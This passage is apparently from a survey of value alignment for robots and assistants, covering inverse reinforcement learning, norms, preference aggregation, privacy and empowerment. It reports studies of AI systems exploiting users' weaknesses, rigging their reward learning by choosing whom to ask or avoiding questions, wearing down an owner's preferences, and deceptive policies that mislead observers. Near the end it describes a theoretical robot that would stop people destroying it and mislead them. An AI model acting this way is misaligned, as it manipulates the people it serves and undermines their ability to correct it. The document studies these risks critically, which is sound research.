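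### The values behind preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong place to start because people construct them from their values and reasons. A preference shows only that someone ranks one option above another. The robot in the rug room might know that its owner minds crossing the rug as much as taking 3.4 extra steps. She might mind because the rug is hard to clean, because it belonged to her grandmother, or because she once slipped on it. The robot would need to know her reason to predict how much she would mind crossing a cheap doormat.

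An engineer could add features for cleaning, sentimental value and slipperiness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this helps but isn't enough, because some values aren't properties that a robot can simply measure. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, the robot has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brings them closer to doing it.

They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately by each of her values, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Sometimes she can't complete the weighing. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A reward function gives each option a number, so one option must be better than the other or the two must be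 exactly equal. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in the new country should be enough to decide the choice, but for many people it wouldn't be.

Much of what engineers do with IRL is compatible with this criticism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a journey, in which people are willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Google's route finder clearly performs a task of this kind. Their objection applies to a machine that assists someone over many years and in most parts of her life. Her preferences will change over that time, in some cases because of the machine's own actions.

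*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. The sample started from four papers about learning from human feedback and training AI assistants, so it is better evidence about language models than about robots that use inverse reinforcement learning.

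Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose what they call thick models of value. They object that revealed preferences mix values with impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and passing fads. For example, two people who both put their careers ahead of their relationships reveal the same preference, even if one is ambitious and the other is giving in to pressure. Economists have tried to correct for this by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. But someone must first decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and they can't work that out from the preferences alone.

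A thick model would restrict what can count as a value and record how values support each other, such as caring about health in order to be there for one's children. Edelman and colleagues hope that an assistant with such a model could work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not just the longest possible life. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, so people building robots can't yet use it in place of IRL.

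### What people do and the rules they accept

People break rules that they would defend if asked. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that a robot using IRL will learn wrongdoing as readily as good conduct. In their example, a simulated shopper can buy a trinket for 30 dollars or steal it. The trinket is worth 60 to the shopper, and the penalty for getting caught is 100. Buying is worth 30, and stealing is worth $60-100p$, where $p$ is the chance of getting caught. If we ignore a tiny penalty for time spent in the shop, stealing is better whenever $p$ is below 0.3. A robot that inferred its reward from such shoppers would learn to steal. This conclusion follows from the set-up, though Arnold and colleagues didn't test it in an experiment.

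A robot can learn more from honest shoppers, but only in shops where stealing would otherwise be worth more than paying. If the chance of getting caught is 5 per cent, stealing is worth 55, which is 25 more than paying, so anyone who pays must attach a penalty of at least 25 to theft itself. If the chance is 50 per cent, stealing is worth 10, which is less than paying, so even someone with no objection to theft would pay. A robot that learned only from the second shop would have no reason to pay at an unattended stall.

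Other rules depend on what happened earlier. Arnold and colleagues prove that a reward for states and actions can't capture some of these rules, using an abstract example in which the right action alternates. In an everyday case, two children, Ann and Ben, take turns in the front seat of a car. If the robot's description of the situation records only that both are waiting by the car, a reward can favour Ann, favour Ben or rate them equally, but it can't require the robot to alternate. If the robot always picks the same child, or picks at random, it will break the rule on about half the trips.

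An engineer can fix this by recording who sat in front last time. Arnold and colleagues agree, but object that something other than IRL has to decide which parts of the past matter. A robot that recorded its entire history to avoid missing anything would never be in the same situation twice, so it couldn't apply what it had learned.

They propose a hybrid in which the robot has explicit rules as well as a reward. It first finds the actions that best satisfy the rules, then picks the one with the highest reward. They illustrate this with a small grid that has two destinations, the easier of which is off limits. An ordinary learner goes to the easier one, while a robot with the rule goes to the other. People could give a robot such rules in plain language, and it might also learn some by watching people, using methods that look for rules instead of rewards. An owner can inspect and correct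 a rule more easily than a reward inferred from thousands of observations.

Rules can also conflict. In one of their examples, cooling children off with a fire hydrant during a heat wave breaks emergency limits on water use. To satisfy the rules "as far as possible", somebody then has to decide which rule matters more, much as the designer of a reward has to set its weights.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a similar view but argue that a machine should follow the norms that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should do what a good assistant would do. The assistant should admit that it is unsure what the person wants, and it shouldn't pretend to know which option is best when she finds them impossible to rank. It should leave her free to change her mind, and it should refuse to harm other people on her behalf.

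The assistant would still need to learn her preferences, since it can't make her a good cup of coffee without knowing how she likes it. It would use them to work out how to help, but they would no longer define what good help is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language model training already works somewhat like this. The people who rate a model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

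### Behaviour as evidence

Defenders of IRL can accept much of this, because they don't have to let behaviour decide what a robot should do. Russell's proposal already treats behaviour only as information, so his robot would interpret a cigarette bought in a weak moment rather than take it as an order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also regard preferences as useful evidence about values. But Russell's robot uses the evidence to find out what people prefer, while theirs uses it to serve people's values within norms that people have agreed on.

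Engineers can also combine behaviour with other evidence. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025), advanced drivers recorded 22 laps of a test track, driving either comfortably or quickly as instructed. The researchers used four of the five resulting styles only to form an initial estimate of what people might like. The system then learned from comparisons between pairs of rides, and the researchers tested it with a simulated user based on the fifth style.

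*Drive My Way* (2026) combines a user's long-term preferences with short-term instructions. Human raters judged that it followed these instructions better than two rival systems did. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) still assume that people want a car that drives as they do, but their system lets the user change the driving style by entering a number. A user who would be alarmed by a car that copies her driving can therefore choose a gentler style.

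What people say is not a safe replacement for what they do. In the experiment by Basu and colleagues, roughly half of the participants on each task couldn't recognise their own style, so if they had asked for a car that "drives like me", they could have got a style they didn't have in mind. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* notes that most drivers don't know which settings they prefer. Edelman and colleagues also criticise systems that take their values from written text, partly because political slogans can capture such systems.

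For a car, it is sensible to start from how someone drives, make the ride a little more cautious, and let her adjust it. This works because she can try the result and soon tell whether she likes it. The smoker's case is harder because his statement conflicts with his behaviour, and he can't learn which to trust by smoking another cigarette. A robot that combines the two still needs a reason to favour one. It could ask him, but his answer may depend on the day it asks.

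### Whose behaviour counts

When a robot learns from many people, someone must choose whose behaviour it learns from. Gabriel asks whether the data should include everyone or leave out people who are manifestly unethical or unreasonable. Either choice requires a moral judgement before any learning starts. Recordings of traffic, for example, include people who speed. The research on driving styles raises a related problem, because researchers ask only the person in the car, who may enjoy an aggressive ride, and not the pedestrians who share the risk.

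One answer is to add up everybody's preferences. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this. It assumes that each person's preferences over risky options are consistent enough to represent with a utility function $U_i$, and that the same is true of the machine. It also assumes that people have the same beliefs, and that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The machine's utility must then be a weighted sum:

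$$U(x)=k_1U_1(x)+k_2U_2(x)+\dots+k_nU_n(x)$$

Neither the theorem nor people's behaviour determines what the weights $k_i$ should be. Suppose the owner of the rug has a flatmate who minds crossings less. His penalty for a crossing is 2 steps, and hers is 3.39. The robot faces a three-step detour. If both people's steps count equally, going around has a total penalty of 6 and crossing 5.39, so the robot crosses. If her rewards count more than about 2.6 times as much as his, the robot should go around. Doubling all of one person's rewards doesn't change which options that person prefers, so the robot can't find the right ratio by watching the two of them. If it assumes the same rationality parameter $\beta$ for both, it will treat whoever chooses more consistently as feeling more strongly.

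Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that equal weights can be unfair even when a robot can compare people's feelings. Most users might enjoy a language model that writes out copyrighted stories, but this wouldn't justify ignoring the copyright holders, who could reasonably have a veto. When raters judge whether something is harmful, the majority may overlook an insult that they never have to face, so it can be better to ask the people most affected. In the flat, the person who owns the rug and has to clean it may deserve the final say, even if adding up everyone's preferences favours a different choice.

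They therefore propose that the people affected by a machine negotiate the norms it follows. Gabriel similarly thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it into machines. Agreeing on a few rules should be easier than agreeing on a single scale for everything people care about.

People may still fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this matters little when a machine barely affects anyone but its user, since each person can have one that follows her own wishes. When a machine does affect others, they hope people can agree on at least minimal safety standards. They also suggest that machines could follow the norms people would agree to if they negotiated. This would avoid much of the negotiation, but the machine would have to predict an agreement that nobody has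 made. It would have even less evidence for that prediction than for what one person wants, and the people affected would need a way to tell it when it was wrong.

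## The objection that knowing people gives power over them

Several replies to the earlier objections involve robots learning more about people, by watching them in more settings or by modelling their mistakes. Some critics think this knowledge is itself dangerous. If a machine can tell what someone wants and when she is likely to make a mistake, whoever controls the machine can use this against her.

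### Preferences, behaviour and errors

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, distinguish three things a machine could learn about a person: what she prefers, what she will do, and how her decisions depart from perfect rationality. In IRL, these are her reward, her policy and the errors in her decision model. Learning about one reveals something about the others. A machine that has learned her preferences can predict much of her behaviour, and one that has learned both her behaviour and her errors can infer her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer preferences, so a robot that uses IRL needs some account of her errors.

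Gorman and Armstrong rank what a machine could learn about a person by how dangerous it would be if the machine's goals differed from hers. Her preferences are the least dangerous, her behaviour is more dangerous, and her errors alone are the most dangerous. A machine that has information only about her preferences must offer her something she values to achieve its goals, while one that has information only about her errors must exploit them. For example, a household robot that earns its maker a commission on shopping could sell its owner good coffee if it had learned that she likes it. If it had learned only that she agrees to anything when she is tired, it would make its offers late at night.

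The argument also applies to robots whose makers mean well. Developers will probably have to refine a robot's assumptions about people by trial and error, so for a time it will have a partly wrong goal and a growing ability to predict how people react. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn values directly instead of learning people's biases and then deducing values from behaviour. This conflicts with the usual remedy for robots that misread human errors, which is to model those errors better.

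### A recommender paid for completed views

Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the danger with a simulated system that recommends one video a day, chosen from 1,000 new ones. Five numbers describe how a video relates to people's preferences, such as its genre and storyline, and five describe its tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching preferences and five matching weaknesses. If $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses, the chance that she watches to the end is

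$$P(\text{watch})=e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$$

She benefits from a video only through how well it matches her preferences. A video she watches is worth $10-100\Delta_R^2$ to her, and whatever she would otherwise have done is worth 0. Four of the systems try to maximise completed views, and a fifth always picks the video she would like best. The results are averages over 150 users.

| What the system knows at the start | What it aims for | Videos watched | Value to users |
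|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences and errors | Completed views | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Errors only | Completed views | Between the rows above and below | Worst at first, then improves towards −2.4 |
| Nothing | Completed views | Under 40% at first, then rises | Negative, between the rows above and below |
| Preferences only | Completed views | Same as errors only | Least harmful of these four at first, then falls towards −2.4 |
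| Preferences | The video she would like best | About 46% | About +3 |

The simulation doesn't test whether knowing a user's errors is more dangerous than knowing their preferences, because its model makes both equally useful for getting views. Knowledge of errors does more harm in the simulation only because the formula for the user's benefit counts preferences and ignores tricks.

The figure of −2.4 also depends on how the researchers valued the user's time. A 77 per cent chance of watching means $\Delta_R^2+\Delta_p^2$ is about 0.26. By symmetry, about half of that comes from a mismatch with her preferences, so each video she watches is worth roughly $10-13=-3$, and 77 per cent of that is about −2.4. If her alternatives were a little less attractive, so that the formula started from 14 instead of 10, the fully informed system would leave her slightly better off. The system that serves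 her preferences would still do much better, at nearly 5.

The most useful comparison for robots is between the last two rows. Both systems start with accurate information about what the user likes, but one harms her and the other helps her because they have different goals. A household robot that pursues its owner's reward is like the system in the last row, while one that earns money from her attention or purchases is like the systems in the other rows, even if it learned about her in the same way.

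A real owner can also notice that the robot is wasting her time and get rid of it, whereas the simulated users never learn or leave. On the other hand, the simulated system only picks the most promising video each day and never tries to change what a user likes.

Gorman and Armstrong also warn about information that a machine has stored but can't yet use. They modelled a system that learns one of the user's ten numbers each time she rejects a video. At first it performed no better than the system with no information about her, but it soon came close to the fully informed one. Similarly, a software update could let a robot learn much more from several years of recordings than its owner expected when she allowed them.

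### Steering real people

An experiment supports the claim that predicting people's behaviour gives a machine some power over it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw a happy or sad face. They then used this model to train a second program to get players to favour one square. The program set in advance which choices would earn a happy face, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't give the target square more rewards than the other.

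When 157 new people played against the program, they picked the target square 70 per cent of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards, which might suggest 50 per cent. The program mostly assigned rewards to the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square.

The game had very little at stake, and the program controlled all the feedback in it, which is far more control than a household robot would have. In a 2021 press release from CSIRO, the Australian research agency where he worked, Dezfouli described the research as "theoretical". But the predictive model didn't contain an inferred reward, so banning IRL wouldn't remove this kind of power. Dezfouli and colleagues also point out that the same method can be used for cooperation, and in another game they trained a program to bring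 about fair outcomes.

Robots can also steer people in order to learn from them. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot helped cook one of 30 meals without knowing which. Many recipes begin the same way, so the robot chose actions that were useful for most of them and that led its partner towards a step where the recipes differ. In simulation, recipes took 18.7 steps on average. This method added 0.70 steps, while three other methods added between 7.02 and 11.0. The test with a real robot consisted of two case studies in which one of the researchers was the cook.

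The researchers used the same idea in a game of hide-and-seek, where steering the hider towards revealing positions helped the robot catch its opponent sooner. Unlike a cook, who benefits when the robot discovers her goal, the hider is worse off. Whether people should welcome the technique therefore depends on how the robot uses what it learns.

### Choosing the answer by choosing whom to ask

A robot that is still learning its reward function may also have a reason to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. In the example, reward is easier to earn as a banker, so a child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" has a reason to choose the answer by asking the mother.

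They call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change the reward it should expect to end up with. The process is unriggable if this expectation is the same under every policy:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{learned}}\mid\pi]=\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{learned}}\mid\pi']\quad\text{for all }\pi,\pi'$$

This condition isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The reward for white winning and the reward for black winning each still have a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the program should make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends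 only on facts the learner can't change, so that asking a question can only reveal those facts.

They compared the two kinds of learner in a small grid, where collecting money gives the banker's reward of 10, collecting a stethoscope gives the doctor's reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. The table gives each learner's average score, counting the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | Learner that can influence its reward | Uninfluenceable learner |
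|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

In the second case, the first learner knows what its parents would say. But its learning rule treats both careers as equally likely to be right until it asks, so it scores better by its own measure if it never asks. A household robot with a similar rule might avoid its owner whenever she was likely to give it more work.

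Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the correct reward by what would have happened if the learner had followed a fixed default policy. For example, a person could tell a robot to pursue the goal she would have written down in an hour's time if nobody had switched it on. The robot could still forge a note, but the forgery wouldn't be evidence of what she would have written. However, the designers have to define this hypothetical situation precisely before they switch the robot on. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, and many people would want to be able to modify it.

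Russell's assistance game avoids the problem by assuming that the robot can't change the person's goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows what the person wants to change from round to round, but it fixes the whole sequence of preferences before play begins, so the assistant still can't affect them.

### When the robot can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops this assumption. It adds the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the MDP and lets the machine's actions change it. In one example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would rate his first exposure to conspiracy content at −100 but, once converted, would rate each later one at +100. If the system maximises his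 total ratings over three or more steps, its optimal policy is to convert him.

The same incentive can arise with the rug. Suppose the robot makes one trip a day past it. Going around takes two extra steps, and each crossing bothers the owner as much as 3.39 extra steps would. If the robot crosses every day, she stops minding for good after 30 days. Crossing therefore has a total penalty of about 102, all of it in those 30 days, while going around has a penalty of 2 a day. If the robot plans for 30 days, it goes around, for a total penalty of 60. If it plans for more than 51 days, it does better to cross the rug until she stops minding.

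Carroll and colleagues show that making the robot plan over a shorter period removes some of its incentives to influence people, but not all of them. Some kinds of influence increase reward immediately, and short-term planning can leave out their later harms. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

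Another approach is to specify whose judgement counts when her preferences change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this, which are applied here to the robot and the rug over a year.

| The robot's actions are judged by | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants on each day | Crosses until she stops minding | Rewards the robot for changing her |
| What she wants at the end | Crosses from the first day | Ignores her earlier objections completely |
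| What she wanted at the start | Goes around for good | Holds her to preferences she may outgrow |
| What she would have wanted without the robot | Goes around | Doesn't let the robot help her improve her preferences |
| What she wants on each day, with any influence forbidden | Goes around | May leave the robot almost nothing it can do |
| What she wants today, ignoring the future | Goes around | Prevents planning and still allows influence that pays at once |
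| One version of her that the designer trusts | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version of her, each of which must be at least as well off as without the robot | Acts only if no version loses | Often permits only inaction |

IRL comes closest to the third row if a robot learns a reward once and then pursues it. This can go badly even if the robot learned the reward correctly. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Relearning the reward periodically may not help, because the machine may already have changed what the person says he wants.

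These examples show that each rule can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the machine already knows how its actions change people's preferences, which a real robot would have to learn. They are still cautiously optimistic that machines can find acceptable compromises, because people manage to help each other without a theory of whose past or future wishes should count.

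### What a learned reward discloses

Information about someone's preferences can harm her even if the robot never tries to steer her. Suppose a robot learns that its owner treats each stair as equal to two steps on the flat, and a year later as equal to eight. She may have a bad knee that she hasn't told anybody about. Her routes might also reveal which member of the household she avoids, or how often she gets up at night. A learned reward can also be compact, which makes it easy to copy or sell. A company that deletes the recordings but keeps the weights still has much of what the recordings revealed.

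A robot that acts on its owner's reward may also reveal that reward to anyone who watches the robot. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) used IRL to simulate an attacker who knows the surroundings and the machine's policy, and tries to reconstruct the reward that produced it. The defences they tested used differential privacy, which adds random noise during learning so that a small change in the private data hardly changes the result. A setting called the privacy budget controls the noise, and a smaller budget gives more privacy.

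They tested eight such defences in 24 simulated grids with privacy budgets from 0.1 to 10, and compared them with no privacy at all. The error in the reconstructed reward didn't depend on the budget, so adding noise didn't make the reward harder to recover. One likely reason is that differential privacy hides small differences between rewards, while a useful policy still has to lead to the goal. The result is weaker evidence that the attack works well, because many rewards fit the same policy, and the error could also stay the same if the attacker recovered the reward poorly at every setting.

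*Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) makes a similar criticism of noise and adds that noise makes the machine's performance erratic. It proposes choosing behaviour that misleads the observer instead. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) develops this idea against an observer who uses IRL. One of its methods leads the observer to infer a wrong reward, no matter which one, and another leaves the observer unsure which of two objectives is real.

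These defences are designed to hide a machine's objectives, and they would be tiresome for a person at home. Someone who takes the two-step detour on eight trips in ten could hide her dislike of crossing the rug by behaving as if $w$ were 0. With $\beta=1$, she would have to cross on about 88 per cent of trips instead of 20. Each extra crossing is worse for her than the detour by the equivalent of 1.39 steps, so she would lose nearly one step per trip on average. It would be easier to limit what the robot records and to keep the learned reward on the robot, though that doesn't help against a visitor who can watch the robot work.

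### What European law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats much of this as profiling, which Article 4(4) defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as preferences, behaviour and movements. A company's inference of an identifiable customer's reward from how she moves around her home would closely fit this definition. The regulation exempts purely household activities, but under recital 18 it still applies to companies that provide the means of processing personal data for them. Profiling is legal if the company has a lawful basis for it, and Article 9 sets stricter conditions for data that reveal sensitive matters such as health. Article 22's rules on fully automated decisions apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so they would not cover a robot's choice of route around a rug.

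Article 5 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, with the same harm threshold. A robot that wore down its owner's objection to dirty rugs would almost certainly fall below that threshold, and a recommender that wasted a little of her time every day might too. The listed vulnerabilities also don't include being tired late at night.

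Article 5 also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but this ban doesn't generally extend to the home. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers inferring intentions as well as emotions, but only from biometric data. A robot that inferred someone's intentions from her face or the way she walked might therefore count as an emotion recognition system, while one that used only her position on a floor plan probably wouldn't.

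### The harm done by ignorance

Defenders of IRL can reply that a robot which doesn't know what people want also harms them. In one of the cooking trials by Ghose and colleagues, the cook was making a smoothie, but a robot using a rival method misjudged the recipe. It poured tomato into the pan instead of the blender, fetched lettuce that nobody needed and took ten extra steps. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, the system that began with no knowledge of its users also left them worse off, and at first it did more harm than the system that knew their preferences. It then learned about them from what they watched, without needing to be given a model of their errors.

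Carroll and colleagues argue that most systems that deal with people will change their preferences whether or not anyone intends it, so leaving this influence out of the model is "not a solution". A designer who wants a robot to avoid changing people's preferences has to predict how it might change them, and a manipulator would need the same prediction.

This reply is convincing about preferences but less so about errors. A robot can often learn how its owner likes her coffee by asking, without a detailed model of when her judgement fails. If it has to infer her preferences from her behaviour, it is reasonable to give it such a model, as long as it uses the model only to interpret what she does and acts in her interests. The owner may be unable to check this, and the company can change the robot's goal in a later update and keep what it has learned about her.

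## The case for helping people without inferring what they want

A robot that never inferred what its owner wanted couldn't mistake her slips for preferences, and its maker would have no record of her preferences to exploit. Some researchers think such a robot could still be useful, because it could give her more options and let her choose. *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person whose hallway is full of heavy objects. A robot could guess where she is going and carry her there, or it could move the objects and let her walk. It could also ask her what she wants.

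### Measuring what a person can do

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. For a person in state $s$ who takes a sequence of $T$ actions $A$ and ends up in state $S_T$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(A\mid s)} I(A;S_T\mid s)=\max_{p(A\mid s)}\big[H(S_T\mid s)-H(S_T\mid A,s)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy in bits. The first term measures how varied the later states are, and the second measures how much of that variation remains once we know what she did. The difference is the information her actions carry about the later state. The maximum is taken over every way she could choose her actions, so empowerment depends on what she could do rather than what she usually does.

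Suppose a box in a doorway confines someone to the four squares of her hall. Suppose also that every move succeeds, that she can stand still, and that $T$ is long enough for her to reach any accessible square. She can then end up on any of the four, so her empowerment is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. If a robot lifts the box onto a shelf, she can also reach the doorway square and the 11 squares of the living room beyond it. That makes 16 squares, so her empowerment rises to $\log_2 16=4$ bits. Clearing a second doorway into the same room would add only one more square. If the floor were so slippery that she slid to a random square whatever she did, her empowerment would be zero, even though she could end up anywhere.

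To calculate this, the robot needs to know how she can move, but not where she wants to go or how well she makes decisions.

### Trapped people and moon landings

Du and colleagues add empowerment to a robot's ordinary reward, which covers general matters such as avoiding collisions:

$$R=R_{\text{original}}+c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The first test of the idea used a small grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The robot could move the blocks but couldn't see her goal. It was compared with a robot that inferred the goal from her movements. The average number of steps to the goal excludes the trials in which she never reached it.

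| What the robot did | Success from a corner | Steps | Success from the centre | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two options, one correct | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two options, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every square in the grid | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increased her empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |

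Goal inference worked better when the list of goals was short and included the right one. Empowerment was more reliable when the list was long or left out the right goal, although the person took longer to reach it. Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on the person's actual goal, because she then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the robot no further evidence. A real person would presumably have pointed at the block or complained. Du and colleagues note that the robot could also recover by switching to empowerment, since moving the block would give her more places to go.

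They then recruited 20 people to play a moon-landing game with a copilot, a program that could change their commands. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the copilot simulated ten random flights from the current position and measured how widely their end points spread. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one trained without the empowerment term. The copilot trained with empowerment mostly kept the craft steady, which made it easier to steer. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot made the craft hover and prevented the player from landing.

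This study isn't a clean test of helping without knowing the goal. Both copilots had trained with a reward for landing at the right site, although neither could see where it was. The study also didn't test a copilot that inferred the site from a list of possible ones.

### Removing the model of the person's reward

Simulating random futures works poorly in complicated surroundings. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead train the robot to increase what they call effective empowerment:

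$$I(a^H_t;s^+\mid s_t)$$

Here $a^H_t$ is the person's current action and $s^+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. The robot learns to predict that later state both with and without her current action. It earns more reward when knowing her action makes the later state easier to predict. The robot has to observe her actions, but it doesn't need a model of her reward.

With two blocks in the grid, this method did about as well as the one by Du and colleagues, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better, and the older method did worse than a robot that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a simulated player trained by behavioural cloning as the other cook. The table gives average scores.

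| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Older empowerment method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In tests without real people, the new method beat the robot that inferred a reward in all three kitchens. But that robot did about as well as random movement in two kitchens and much worse than random movement in the third, so these results are weak evidence about robots that use IRL with well-chosen features.

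Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and reward. If the robot looks far enough ahead,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the discounted total of effective empowerment and $J$ is the person's average reward. Raising $\mathcal{E}$ therefore raises the minimum that $J$ can be. The proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, that every state is reachable and that her possible rewards are spread evenly over the states. But $J$ is an average over all those possible rewards, so the result promises nothing to a person who has one particular goal.

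Effective empowerment depends on what a person actually does, so it gives odd results for people with firm habits. If the person in the hall always walks to the same chair once the box is gone, her actions carry no information and her effective empowerment is zero, no matter how much she likes the chair.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses this property in an assistant for programmers. If a language model can easily predict what a programmer will type next, typing it herself adds little to her influence over the program. The assistant therefore learns to fill in the predictable part and stop where she has a real decision to make.

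In a test with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained model's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and they were roughly half as long. The study is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops its suggestions at the right point, but other ways of training a model to do this might have worked as well. The assistant also has to predict behaviour, which Gorman and Armstrong considered more dangerous to hand over to a machine than preferences.

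### Options nobody asked for

Suppose a second box in the flat blocks the bathroom, which has three squares and a doorway. Moving that box would let the person in the hall reach 8 squares, giving her 3 bits of empowerment, while clearing the living room would give her 4. A robot that can move only one box will clear the living room even if she urgently needs the bathroom. Its designer could give the bathroom squares extra weight, but would then be deciding what matters to her. Counting all squares equally is also a decision about what matters, and it makes the robot's choice depend on how finely the designer divides each room.

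Some people also want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel less freely. A robot that maximised the parents' empowerment might discourage them from having the child. The smoker who tells his robot to throw out his cigarettes deliberately gives up an option, and a robot that only tried to keep his options open would have a reason to refuse.

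A person can also have too many options to choose well among them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to fix this by measuring how reliably a person can reach each possible goal:

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

$C_h(g)$ is her chance of reaching goal $g$ if she wants it, reduced for delay. Setting $\zeta$ above 1 makes two certain outcomes count for more than two coin tosses. For a Boltzmann-rational person choosing from a menu, the best number of options is about

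$$k=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With $\zeta=2$, the robot should offer six options if her $\beta$ is 2, but only two if it is 1. Adjusting the number of options to her $\beta$ is more sensible than offering as many as possible, but it requires a model of how she makes decisions, which empowerment was supposed to avoid. If the robot overestimates her $\beta$, it will offer too many options.

Heitzig and Potham's paper is entirely theoretical. Some of the behaviour it derives is welcome, such as asking for confirmation before doing something irreversible. Other behaviour is less welcome. The robot would usually let people pause it but would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. It might also mislead people about how others will behave if the false belief helps them coordinate. The designer has to choose seven parameters, including how much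 the future counts and how much the robot should favour the least powerful people.

### When helping one person hinders another

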